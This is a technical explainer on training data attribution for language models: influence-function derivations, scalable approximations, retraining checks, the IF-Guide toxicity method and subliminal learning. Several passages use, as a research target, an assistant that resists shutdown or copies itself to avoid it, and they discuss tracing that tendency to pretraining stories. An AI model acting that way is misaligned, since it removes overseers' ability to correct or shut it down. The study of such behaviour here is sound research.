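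Measures of resemblance are also poor substitutes for gradient scores when the whole ranking matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Rankings from methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately, but agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied by task.

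### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics into deep learning in 2017. This technique avoids retraining by calculating how much the fitted model would change if a document's weight in training changed very slightly.

Suppose a corpus has N documents. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on document z, which is high when the model gives the document's actual tokens low probabilities. Let J(θ) be the average loss over all N documents, and let θ* be the parameters that minimise it. Now add a small extra weight ε to document z:

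θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each document already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes z, and setting it to 1/N adds a second copy.

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) must vanish:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This must hold for every small value of ε. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

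H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Researchers usually care about a behaviour and not about the parameters themselves. If f(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, the chain rule gives the influence function:

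df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The three terms have the following meanings:

- The document's gradient, ∇L, gives the change in the loss on the document for a small increase in each parameter. The minus sign is there because extra weight on the document moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss.
- The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the corpus. Where the average loss curves steeply, the other documents hold the parameters in place and the change is small. Where it is nearly flat, the same push moves the parameters much further.
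- The behaviour gradient, ∇f, gives the change in the behaviour for a small increase in each parameter.

A document therefore gets a large score only if it pushes the parameters in directions that affect the behaviour and that the rest of the corpus constrains only weakly. Multiplying the influence by −1/N gives the predicted effect of removing the document.

Attribution requires a numerical measure of the behaviour that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a particular reply to a particular prompt. For a forced choice about shutdown, the measure could be the log-probability of the option in which the assistant copies itself. For behaviour that appears only in free text, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, recommends generating several replies, having another language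 model score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and weighting the replies' gradients by those scores.

### A worked example with five numbers

Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model has one parameter, θ. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data, so θ* is 4.

The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10, which is −6 at the optimum. The second derivative of the average loss is 1, so H⁻¹ is also 1. The behaviour is the value of θ, so its gradient is 1. The influence of 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Removing 10 means setting ε to −1/5, so the predicted change is 6 × (−1/5) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

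| Number removed | Actual change in the mean | Predicted change | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 |

The ranking is right, but every non-zero prediction is 20 per cent too small, so the error is largest for the most influential number. The exact change in θ is the curve 6ε/(1 + ε), while the formula gives 6ε, the straight line tangent to that curve at ε = 0. The line leaves out the effect of removal on the curvature of the loss. With 10 gone, only four numbers determine the estimate instead of five, so it moves further than the formula predicts.

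Every number in this example supplies the same share of the curvature, but when a statistician fits a sloping line, a point far from the others can supply much more than an equal share. If a point supplies a fraction h of the curvature in a one-parameter least-squares fit, the formula predicts only a fraction 1 − h of the true change. For example, it predicts half the true change for a point that supplies half the curvature. The formula's proportional error is therefore largest for the points that most strongly determine the fit.

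A single web page among billions contributes very little to the curvature, so this error is usually negligible for one document. It becomes important when someone adds up the scores of many documents to predict the effect of removing them all.

### From the formula to a language model

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Neural networks break this assumption because many parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training before the loss stops falling. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer describes how the model would respond to reweighting a document.

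Grosse and colleagues dealt with this by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature, and λI adds a small constant in every direction so that an inverse always exists. With this replacement, the score instead approximates the result of starting from the finished model and adjusting it to fit the document slightly better or worse, with penalties for changing its other outputs or moving its parameters far. This is closer to a brief extra round of training than to a new run without the document. Grosse and colleagues tested how well their method approximates this adjustment, but not how well the adjustment matches the effects of real training.

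The other difficulty is the Hessian's size. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, it has about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 95 exabytes, or 95 million terabytes, and the matrix would still have to be inverted. All practical methods therefore avoid constructing the full matrix.

Researchers also save computation by multiplying the behaviour gradient by the inverse Hessian first. This product is the same for every document, so they calculate it only once per behaviour. They then score each document by calculating its gradient and taking the dot product of that gradient with the stored product, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

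### Approximate curvature with EK-FAC

Before 2023, researchers usually estimated the product with the inverse Hessian iteratively. This could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and influence functions had been applied only to models with up to 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to a model with 52 billion parameters by using a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

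EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights combines the signals entering the layer with the error signals coming back from its output. EK-FAC first assumes these two sets of signals are independent, which lets it replace the layer's much larger curvature table with two small tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. These tables supply a set of directions in parameter space. EK-FAC then uses gradients to measure the curvature along each direction, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

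For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature table would have about 281 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million.

This made the inverse Hessian practical to compute, but the researchers still needed a gradient for every document they wanted to score. Calculating gradients for the whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining, and they would have had to repeat it for every query, meaning each model behaviour they wanted to trace. They tried two shortcuts. The first used a word search to select 10,000 candidate texts and scored only those, but this excludes documents that influence the model without sharing words with the query. The second compressed the query side of the calculation so that hundreds of queries fitted in memory at once and each document's gradient could be reused for all of them. They still searched only a fraction of the pretraining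 corpus, and they calculated influence through only one type of layer, which holds most of the parameters.

### Compressed gradients and the storage problem

Researchers could avoid repeating the work by saving every document's gradient, but full gradients are far too large. Take a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size that Tice and colleagues used, and a corpus of 500 million documents. Each gradient has one number per parameter. At two bytes per number, the total is

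500 million × 6.9 billion × 2 bytes = 6.9 exabytes

Random projection reduces this by replacing each gradient with a much shorter list. Each number in the short list is a random weighted sum of the numbers in the original gradient, with the same random weights for every document. Dot products between the short lists then approximate those between the full gradients, and keeping more numbers makes the approximation better. With 65,536 numbers per document, the total becomes

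500 million × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 66 terabytes

This is about 100,000 times smaller and would fit on a few racks of ordinary storage at most. For the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, the same calculation gives about 507 terabytes. Chang and colleagues' index of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, which suggests they stored four bytes per number.

TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses gradients in this way and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions, which requires a much smaller table. It worked well in small tests but failed when Chang and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model. On a measure where 1 means the first result always states the fact in question, TRAK scored 0.401 when searching about 300 candidate sentences and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

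TrackStar changes several steps of this procedure. For each document, it does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss and divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded. This stops a few unusually large entries from dominating.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. It applies an approximate curvature correction, which also reduces the weight of components common to all the queries, such as the wording of a question template.
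4. It scales the list to unit length, so that a long document doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large.

The same steps turn the model's answer into a list of the same length, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. Without scaling to unit length or the curvature correction, 1.5 per cent of facts had a passage stating them among the ten highest-scoring. Scaling raised this to 39 per cent, and the curvature correction raised it further, to 52 per cent.

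The original formula predicts how much a behaviour would change. With the scaling, a TrackStar score lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely two directions match. It can rank documents but doesn't give the size of their effects, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether removing a document would change the rate of misaligned choices by one point or ten.

Chang and colleagues scored their model's entire pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens without first narrowing it by word search. This requires building an index from a gradient for every document, which for a model like those of Tice and colleagues would probably add computation on the order of the original 20,000 chip-hours. Once the index is built, each new query needs only its own gradient and a set of dot products.

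### Methods that follow the training path

EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar normally calculate gradients at one checkpoint, usually the last, so two copies of a document get identical scores even if the model saw one early in training and the other late. But order can matter a lot, as in the OLMo experiment, where safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Methods that follow the training path account for when the model saw each document.

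TracIn, the simplest of these, estimates a document's effect from individual training steps. A step of size η on document z changes the behaviour f by approximately −η ∇f · ∇L(z), and TracIn adds up such products over several saved checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, but it ignores how later training strengthens or weakens the effect of an earlier step.

SOURCE, an approximate unrolling method, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It then estimates how a change in one segment carries through the later segments to the final model.

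MAGIC replays the whole training run and works backwards from the behaviour through every update. This gives the exact derivative of the behaviour with respect to each document's weight in training, apart from numerical error. The calculation needs every intermediate state of the model, but storing them all would take too much space, so the software saves some and recalculates the others. In the version that Quirke and colleagues added, the number of saved states is proportional to the square root of the number of training steps, so a run of a million steps would need on the order of a thousand.

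Another recent method, AdamW-influence, uses the update rule of AdamW, the training algorithm that most developers of language models use. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each parameter's update, so its steps differ from the plain gradient steps that TracIn assumes.

All these methods need records that may be available only to the developer. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish the final parameters but not the intermediate checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore apply MAGIC and SOURCE to these models only for fine-tuning runs they do themselves.

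The next table compares the main methods. The last column gives examples of large applications.

| Method | What it needs | What it calculates | What it returns | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | Gradient products with approximate curvature | Estimated change in behaviour | 52 billion parameters, part of a pretraining corpus |
| TRAK | One or more trained models | Products of compressed gradients with curvature | Scores for ranking | 8 billion parameters, 19.6 million sentences |
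| TrackStar | One checkpoint and optimiser records | Similarity of compressed, rescaled gradients | Ranking | 8 billion parameters, a full corpus of 160 billion tokens |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Sum of gradient products | Approximate total effect of the steps sampled | 110 billion parameters with one checkpoint, 512 sequences |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | Effects carried through a few segments | Estimated change in behaviour | 1.5 billion parameters, 512 sequences |
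| MAGIC | A run it can replay | Derivative through every update | Rate of change for that run | 7 billion parameters with small adapters, 130 million tokens of fine-tuning |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained the 110-billion-parameter result with *dattri-LLM*, another attribution library. They also ran EK-FAC at that size on four Nvidia H200 chips, scoring 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second. Model size therefore limits attribution less than it did in 2023, but corpus size is still a limit. At that rate, a single pass over Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take the four chips about 65 years. A large company could spread the work over thousands of chips, at a cost comparable to other major training expenses.

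Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model, but they trained only adapters, a small set of parameters added to the model. When Liu and colleagues tested MAGIC while training all the parameters, with a limit of one Nvidia B200 chip per run, it ran out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters.

### Checking scores against retraining

The direct way to test attribution scores is to remove some data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in its behaviour with the predicted one. With small models, researchers can do this hundreds of times, using a different random subset of the training data each time. They predict each model's behaviour by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then measure how it actually behaves. The usual summary, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. It is 1 if the predictions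 put the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

The five numbers from earlier show how this works and what it misses. The formula predicts that removing 4 and 10 together will change the mean by −1.2, but the actual change is −2. For 1 and 10, the prediction is −0.6 and the actual change is −1. For 1 and 2, the prediction is +1 and the actual change is +1.67. The predictions rank the three removals correctly, so the rank correlation is 1, even though every prediction is 40 per cent too small. A high score therefore supports using a method to rank sets of documents, but not necessarily to predict how much a behaviour will change.

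Quirke and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Across 400 retrained models and 50 test passages, MAGIC had an average rank correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The last three methods use less compute, and their predictions in this test were better than chance but got much of the order wrong.

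In a different test, Liu and colleagues trained each model on 512 sequences, then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They measured the loss on 64 other passages. The table shows the rank correlations between the attribution scores and the actual changes in loss.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
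| MAGIC | 0.83 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, reduced version | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Methods that follow the training path mostly scored better, though SOURCE scored lower than EK-FAC on the middle model. They can also take much longer to run. On GPT-2, MAGIC took 1,265 seconds for the 64 passages, while EK-FAC took 17. The reduced version of AdamW-influence, which uses a random selection of the gradient's entries, took 28 seconds. Liu and colleagues developed the library that runs this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

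These replays removed one sequence and kept everything else the same, so they test how much that sequence affected one particular run. Biderman and colleagues stress that this differs from its average effect over new runs with different seeds. The replays also cover very little training. Even the Olmo test continued from the released model for only 16 updates on about 65,000 tokens, and it measured the loss on ordinary text rather than the model's values.

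A more practical check is to remove the highest-scoring documents or tokens, retrain the model, and compare the result with random removal. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the fine-tuning tokens that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's answers on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 per cent raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the high-scoring tokens mattered as a group, but it doesn't test the score of any single token.

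Full pretraining is too expensive to repeat even a few hundred times, so researchers need a substitute. One is Chang and colleagues' tail-patch, which trains the model for one extra step on each retrieved passage. This measures the effect of training on a passage once more at the end, whereas attribution usually aims to estimate the effect of leaving it out entirely. A passage that taught the model something early on may add almost nothing at the end, because the model has already learned it. Two findings are reasons for caution about using attribution scores to trace values. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the scores agreed only weakly with real interventions in earlier studies of language models, and *Under the Influence* (2026) found top-scoring texts in pretraining data that lacked the property under study.

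## Why attribution scores are unreliable guides to the sources of values

Attribution scores for neural networks are often poor predictors of how a model would change if it were retrained without certain documents. If a developer removed the documents ranked as most influential on a model's tendency to avoid shutdown and trained it again, the tendency might not weaken as the scores predicted. Values are also harder to trace than facts, because a value affects many outputs and probably comes from many documents.

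### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained several small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained them 20 times, each time leaving out a different random training image. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

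| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished network | Restricted adjustment of the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates had almost no relation to retraining from the original start, but they matched the restricted adjustment fairly well. This is the kind of adjustment that Grosse and colleagues later approximated for large language models. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

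(average change in predictions) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ stands for the finished network's parameters. The middle term raises the loss on the deleted example z, and the other two penalize changes to the network's predictions and to its parameters. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

Bae and colleagues trace most of the gap between attribution estimates and the results of retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can arrive at a different solution. The formula penalizes moving the parameters, which limits the change it can predict. Developers also usually stop training before the loss stops falling, so further training would change the network even if nobody deleted any data. This last cause contributed most in a small language model they tested, and it applies to large ones too.

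Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually assume. They argue that this quantity is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for finding the source of a value, because the restricted adjustment holds the rest of the model's behaviour nearly fixed. The estimate therefore leaves out any effect a document had by changing the direction of early training.

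The near-zero correlations may be partly due to chance, since removing one image among thousands changes a network very little and each column is based on 20 deletions. In the retraining tests that Quirke and colleagues ran on GPT-2, EK-FAC showed better agreement but was still far from reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, also concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

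### Errors that build up during a training run

Methods that follow the training path don't assume a single optimum. If the developer had left document z out of the update at step t, the behaviour f at the final step T would have changed by approximately

ηₜ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate at each step and H is the curvature of the loss. The gradient on the right determines how the document first changed the parameters. Each bracket describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the resulting difference.

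Small errors in the brackets compound. Suppose that each later step shrinks the difference by 1 per cent in some direction. After 500 steps, about 0.7 per cent of it remains. A method that estimated the shrinkage at 1.2 per cent per step would predict about 0.2 per cent, which is too small by a factor of almost three.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors by removing examples from individual updates and repeating the rest of training. On models trained with AdamW, they compared their own method, AdamW-influence, with an older one that assumes plain gradient steps. The table gives the rank correlations between each method's scores and the actual effects at the lowest and highest learning rates tested.

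| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digit images | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In every setting, using the right update rule improved accuracy, but higher learning rates reduced it. In the image networks, rankings of examples from the last few training steps were nearly perfect at every learning rate, while rankings of earlier examples were worse.

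Both patterns make pretraining data harder to trace. Most pretraining text comes long before the end of training, and developers usually use higher learning rates for pretraining than for fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or any language model above about a billion parameters, so nobody knows how large the errors would be for a commercial assistant.

Deng and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a formula that estimates the error in each score without retraining. In small image networks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A developer could use it to set aside the least reliable scores, although these might include most of the scores for early pretraining text. Deng and colleagues also found that, for choosing training data, scores that predicted effects only 2 to 10 steps ahead did as well as or better than scores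 calculated over a whole run. Predicting a finished assistant's values from its pretraining text, however, requires scores that predict effects through the end of training.

### Choosing sample answers to represent a value

A fact can usually be stated in one sentence. To find out where a model learned which country Carleton College is in, a researcher can score training documents by their estimated effect on the probability that the model completes such a sentence with the right country. No single sentence captures an unwillingness to be shut down, so the researcher has to choose sample prompts and replies, score the documents for each pair, and average the results.

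The choice of sample replies can determine which documents rank highest. Suppose a researcher averages each document's scores over ten replies. Document A scores 2 on every reply, and document B scores 30 on one reply and 0 on the other nine. B ranks first, with an average of 3 against A's 2. Without that one reply, B's average falls to 0 and A ranks first. A document with a broad influence on the value would have scores like A's, while B may only share an unusual phrase with one reply.

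Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) met a version of this problem in *IF-GUIDE* when they tried to trace toxic language, such as insults and threats, to training text. They first sampled replies from the model itself, but too few were toxic, and the toxic ones were too alike. They then used RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts and continuations, and kept the continuations that an automatic classifier labelled toxic. They therefore traced toxicity as measured by the classifier, in sentences their model had not written.

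Matlin and colleagues point out that attribution has little signal to trace when a model performs near chance on the test. A base model presents this difficulty for more complex values, because it may seldom produce a coherent plan to avoid shutdown. They also warn that a benchmark score measures only one aspect of a capability, and a test of values has the same limitation.

One remedy is to trace the difference between two replies. For the shutdown scenario, f could be the log-probability that the assistant copies itself minus the log-probability that it accepts the shutdown. Documents that raise both probabilities, perhaps because they use words like "server", then get low scores. The result still depends on which alternative the researcher chooses, since a cheerful acceptance and a reluctant one may rank the documents differently. Matlin and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis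 with other queries, wordings and checkpoints, and testing any conclusion on task formats not used in the attribution.

### Influence spread over many documents

A large effect on values may come from many documents that each contribute almost nothing. Tice and colleagues added about 7.5 million synthetic documents about aligned AIs to a corpus, which lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices by about 36 percentage points, or about 0.000005 points per document on average. No retraining experiment could detect an effect that small, so nobody could check an individual document's score, and ranking such documents by score would mean little.

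A developer would be more interested in the effect of the whole set, but adding up the scores doesn't give it, partly because stories are duplicated and partly because documents can depend on each other. Suppose one document explains how a fictional AI works, another describes how it resisted shutdown, and the model learns from the pair only if it is trained on both. If the pair raises the rate of misaligned choices by 2 points, removing either document lowers it by 2. Adding the two results predicts that removing both would lower the rate by 4 points, when it would actually fall by 2.

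A complete account of how documents affect a model would need a term for every pair of documents and further terms for larger groups. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains about 7.5 billion billion pairs. The usual formula has no such terms, and its linear approximation also gets less accurate as more data is removed. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of a small network's training data, the approximation error rose sharply.

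Grouping documents by topic makes the problem smaller but can hide effects in opposite directions. A category such as "stories about robots" might contain some stories that make misaligned choices more likely and others that make them less likely, so the category as a whole could appear irrelevant. Matlin and colleagues recommend scoring data in the same units that the developer plans to change. Some newer methods also estimate the interactions within a group, but training without the group is still the most direct check.

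### What removing and suppressing toxic text achieved

Coalson and colleagues ran this check for toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score every training example for its influence on toxic continuations. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

The effect was small. Removing up to 10 per cent of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model much worse at ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 21 per cent, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13 per cent.

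Coalson and colleagues found that high-scoring documents often contained many harmless common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that had nothing to do with toxicity. Long documents also tended to be mostly harmless even when a few sentences were toxic. Their method, IF-Guide, deals with this as follows:

1. It subtracts each document's influence on non-toxic continuations from its influence on toxic ones, so that text which helps with both no longer scores highly.
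2. It scores individual tokens instead of whole documents and marks the top 1 per cent.
3. It ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score, which favours dense toxic passages over isolated words.
4. It works down this list, taking the marked tokens and one neighbour on each side, until it has selected 2 per cent of all tokens.

It then leaves the selected tokens in the data but trains the model to avoid them. If T is the set of selected tokens, the training loss is

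−Σ log p(token), over tokens outside T, + λ Σ log p(token), over tokens in T

The first part is ordinary next-token training. The second part penalises the model for giving the selected tokens a high probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Word filtering removes documents that contain banned words. Classifier filtering removes documents flagged by the same toxicity classifier that scored the results.

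| Treatment | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 59.1 |
| Word filtering | 39.0 | 44.8 |
| Classifier filtering | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 43.3 |
| IF-Guide | 5.4 | 6.5 |

Across four models, IF-Guide reduced this percentage by a factor of 7 to 10, and the average score of the most toxic continuation by a factor of 4 to 5.5. It also made the models less fluent. Perplexity rose by 4 per cent in the smallest model and by 29 per cent in a Llama model with a billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues suggest that larger training sets would reduce this loss of fluency.

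The improvement over deletion doesn't measure how much better the new scores are, because the method also switched from deletion to a penalty. A penalty pushes the model away from toxic text, while deletion only stops it from learning more. The scoring probably mattered, since simply taking the highest-scoring tokens had not worked in early trials. But filtering with an ordinary classifier also reduced toxicity more than deleting half the data by influence. This comparison is rough because the filtered corpora received clean replacement text, but it suggests that the content of the text was a better guide to what to delete than document scores were.

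IF-Guide's success also doesn't establish that the selected tokens caused the toxicity. Coalson and colleagues selected the tokens using a billion-parameter model, then applied the penalty while fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that other researchers had pretrained on a different collection of text. The penalty worked there too. In other tests, tokens selected using one model worked nearly as well for the others. Toxic tokens can therefore serve as examples of what to avoid, whether or not a particular model learned its toxicity from them.

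Toxicity is also an unusually easy case. An offensive word in the output is often the same word that appeared in the training text, and a classifier can recognise it in a continuation of 20 tokens. The effect was smaller for implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping in polite language, where the improvement for the billion-parameter Pythia was a factor of 2.2 to 2.4. A willingness to deceive or to resist shutdown may depend on a character's reasons over several paragraphs, in which no single token is objectionable. The study is good evidence that influence scores can help developers suppress a behaviour with recognisable wording, but much weaker evidence that the scores can help them find where a model learned to value its own survival.

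### Methods that give different rankings

A developer could trust the result more if several methods independently picked out the same documents, but Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between the rankings from different kinds of method. They fine-tuned seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general assistant conversations, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the scores that 12 methods gave to 1,000 random training documents.

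They also tried an easier test than comparing whole rankings. They used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only between word-overlap methods and text-embedding models.

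Two gradient methods can also disagree. One rescales gradients as the training algorithm does, and the other corrects them for curvature. On general assistant conversations, one method's results correctly predicted the other's only 56 per cent of the time, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. Of the five datasets, these conversations are the most similar to the data that shapes an assistant's values.

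Elsewhere, the curvature-corrected method's results were easy to predict from those of simpler gradient methods, although the full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the correction preserves information about which of two documents matters more. However, their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so the test would also count a perfectly reversed ranking as perfectly predictable. A developer who relied on a reversed ranking might delete the text that was preventing the unwanted behaviour. For this reason, Matlin and colleagues recommend reporting the direction, size and order of influence separately.

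Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected documents. Some methods grouped refusals of unsafe requests with replies about a model's knowledge cutoff, an unrelated topic. Both are standard replies that don't solve a task, which may be why the model represents them similarly. A developer tracing refusals could therefore get a list of documents about knowledge cutoffs.

This experiment measured agreement between methods, not their accuracy, and it used fine-tuning data. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods estimate different things. Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining several kinds of method for a fuller account of influence. A document that ranks highly under all of them is probably a better candidate for a retraining test, but a document that ranks highly under only one method could still be a cause.

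### Influential text that looks unrelated

People often judge an attribution method by checking whether its top results make sense. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows why this can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and investigates its cause.

Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

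When a model has picked up a preference from lists of numbers, no word search could find the source, and a person who saw those lists at the top of an influence ranking would probably conclude that the method had failed. Gradient methods could find them in principle, since they measure how training on a document changes the model's parameters, whatever the document is about. Top-scoring texts sometimes lack the property under study. The scores may be wrong in these cases, or the texts may have an influence that a reader can't see. Training without those texts would help to show which explanation is right.

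Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning small adapters instead of the whole model, and varied the rank, which limits how complex the adapter's changes can be. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B as the student and wolves as the favourite animal, the share of replies naming wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent at the best rank. It was lower at smaller and larger ranks, and full fine-tuning eliminated the effect. The share reached 50.4 per cent only when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, and it was 12.9 per cent without a system prompt.

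These results make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for values that come from pretraining, because pretraining updates all the parameters and doesn't attach one fixed prompt to every document. But they don't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

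### From the pretraining text to the finished assistant

The scores discussed so far mostly concern a model and the data from the same stage of training. The values that matter to users belong to an assistant that has since been through SFT, preference training and often RL. To trace them to a pretraining document, a method has to estimate

∇f(assistant)ᵀ × S × (the document's effect on the base model's parameters)

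where S describes how a small change in the base model's parameters would change the assistant's parameters after post-training. For SFT, S is a product of brackets like those in the path-following formula, so a method needs records of every update and its errors build up in the same way.

Reinforcement learning also makes attribution harder because the model writes its own training data. A slightly different base model would write different replies, earn different rewards and so learn from different examples. A calculation that replays the recorded run holds the replies fixed, so it misses this effect.

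Researchers can skip S by calculating scores on the base model alone, but those scores ignore everything that post-training did. They can also calculate scores on the finished assistant alone, but those scores use the gradients of pretraining documents at the assistant's final parameters, which may differ from the gradients when the model learned from those documents.

Even perfect attribution scores would depend on the training stage at which they were measured. In the OLMo refusal experiment, a perfect method would have found that the safety text was slightly harmful after SFT and clearly protective after DPO. Matlin and colleagues note more generally that a relationship between data and behaviour may not hold after a change of training stage, corpus or model. None of the tests described here traced the influence of pretraining documents through to the values of an assistant trained with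 SFT, DPO and RL.

### Five claims and the evidence each one needs

Many attribution results are sound for one purpose but don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that a study might try to answer. The table restates each question as a claim about one example, the idea that stories of AIs resisting shutdown make an assistant more likely to resist it.

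| Claim | Evidence needed | What it would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| These stories contributed to the behaviour | Attribution scores, with the target and the assumed data change stated | That such stories would have the same effect in a later run |
| They contributed because the AI resists shutdown | Close reading and a comparison with other explanations, such as shared words or the same source | That the model depends on the feature a reader noticed |
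| The pattern predicts new cases | Correct predictions on data that played no part in finding the pattern | What would happen if a developer changed the training data |
| Removing such stories makes the assistant accept shutdown more often | A controlled comparison that changes only these stories and also checks other behaviour | That the explanation was right, or that the change would work in another model |
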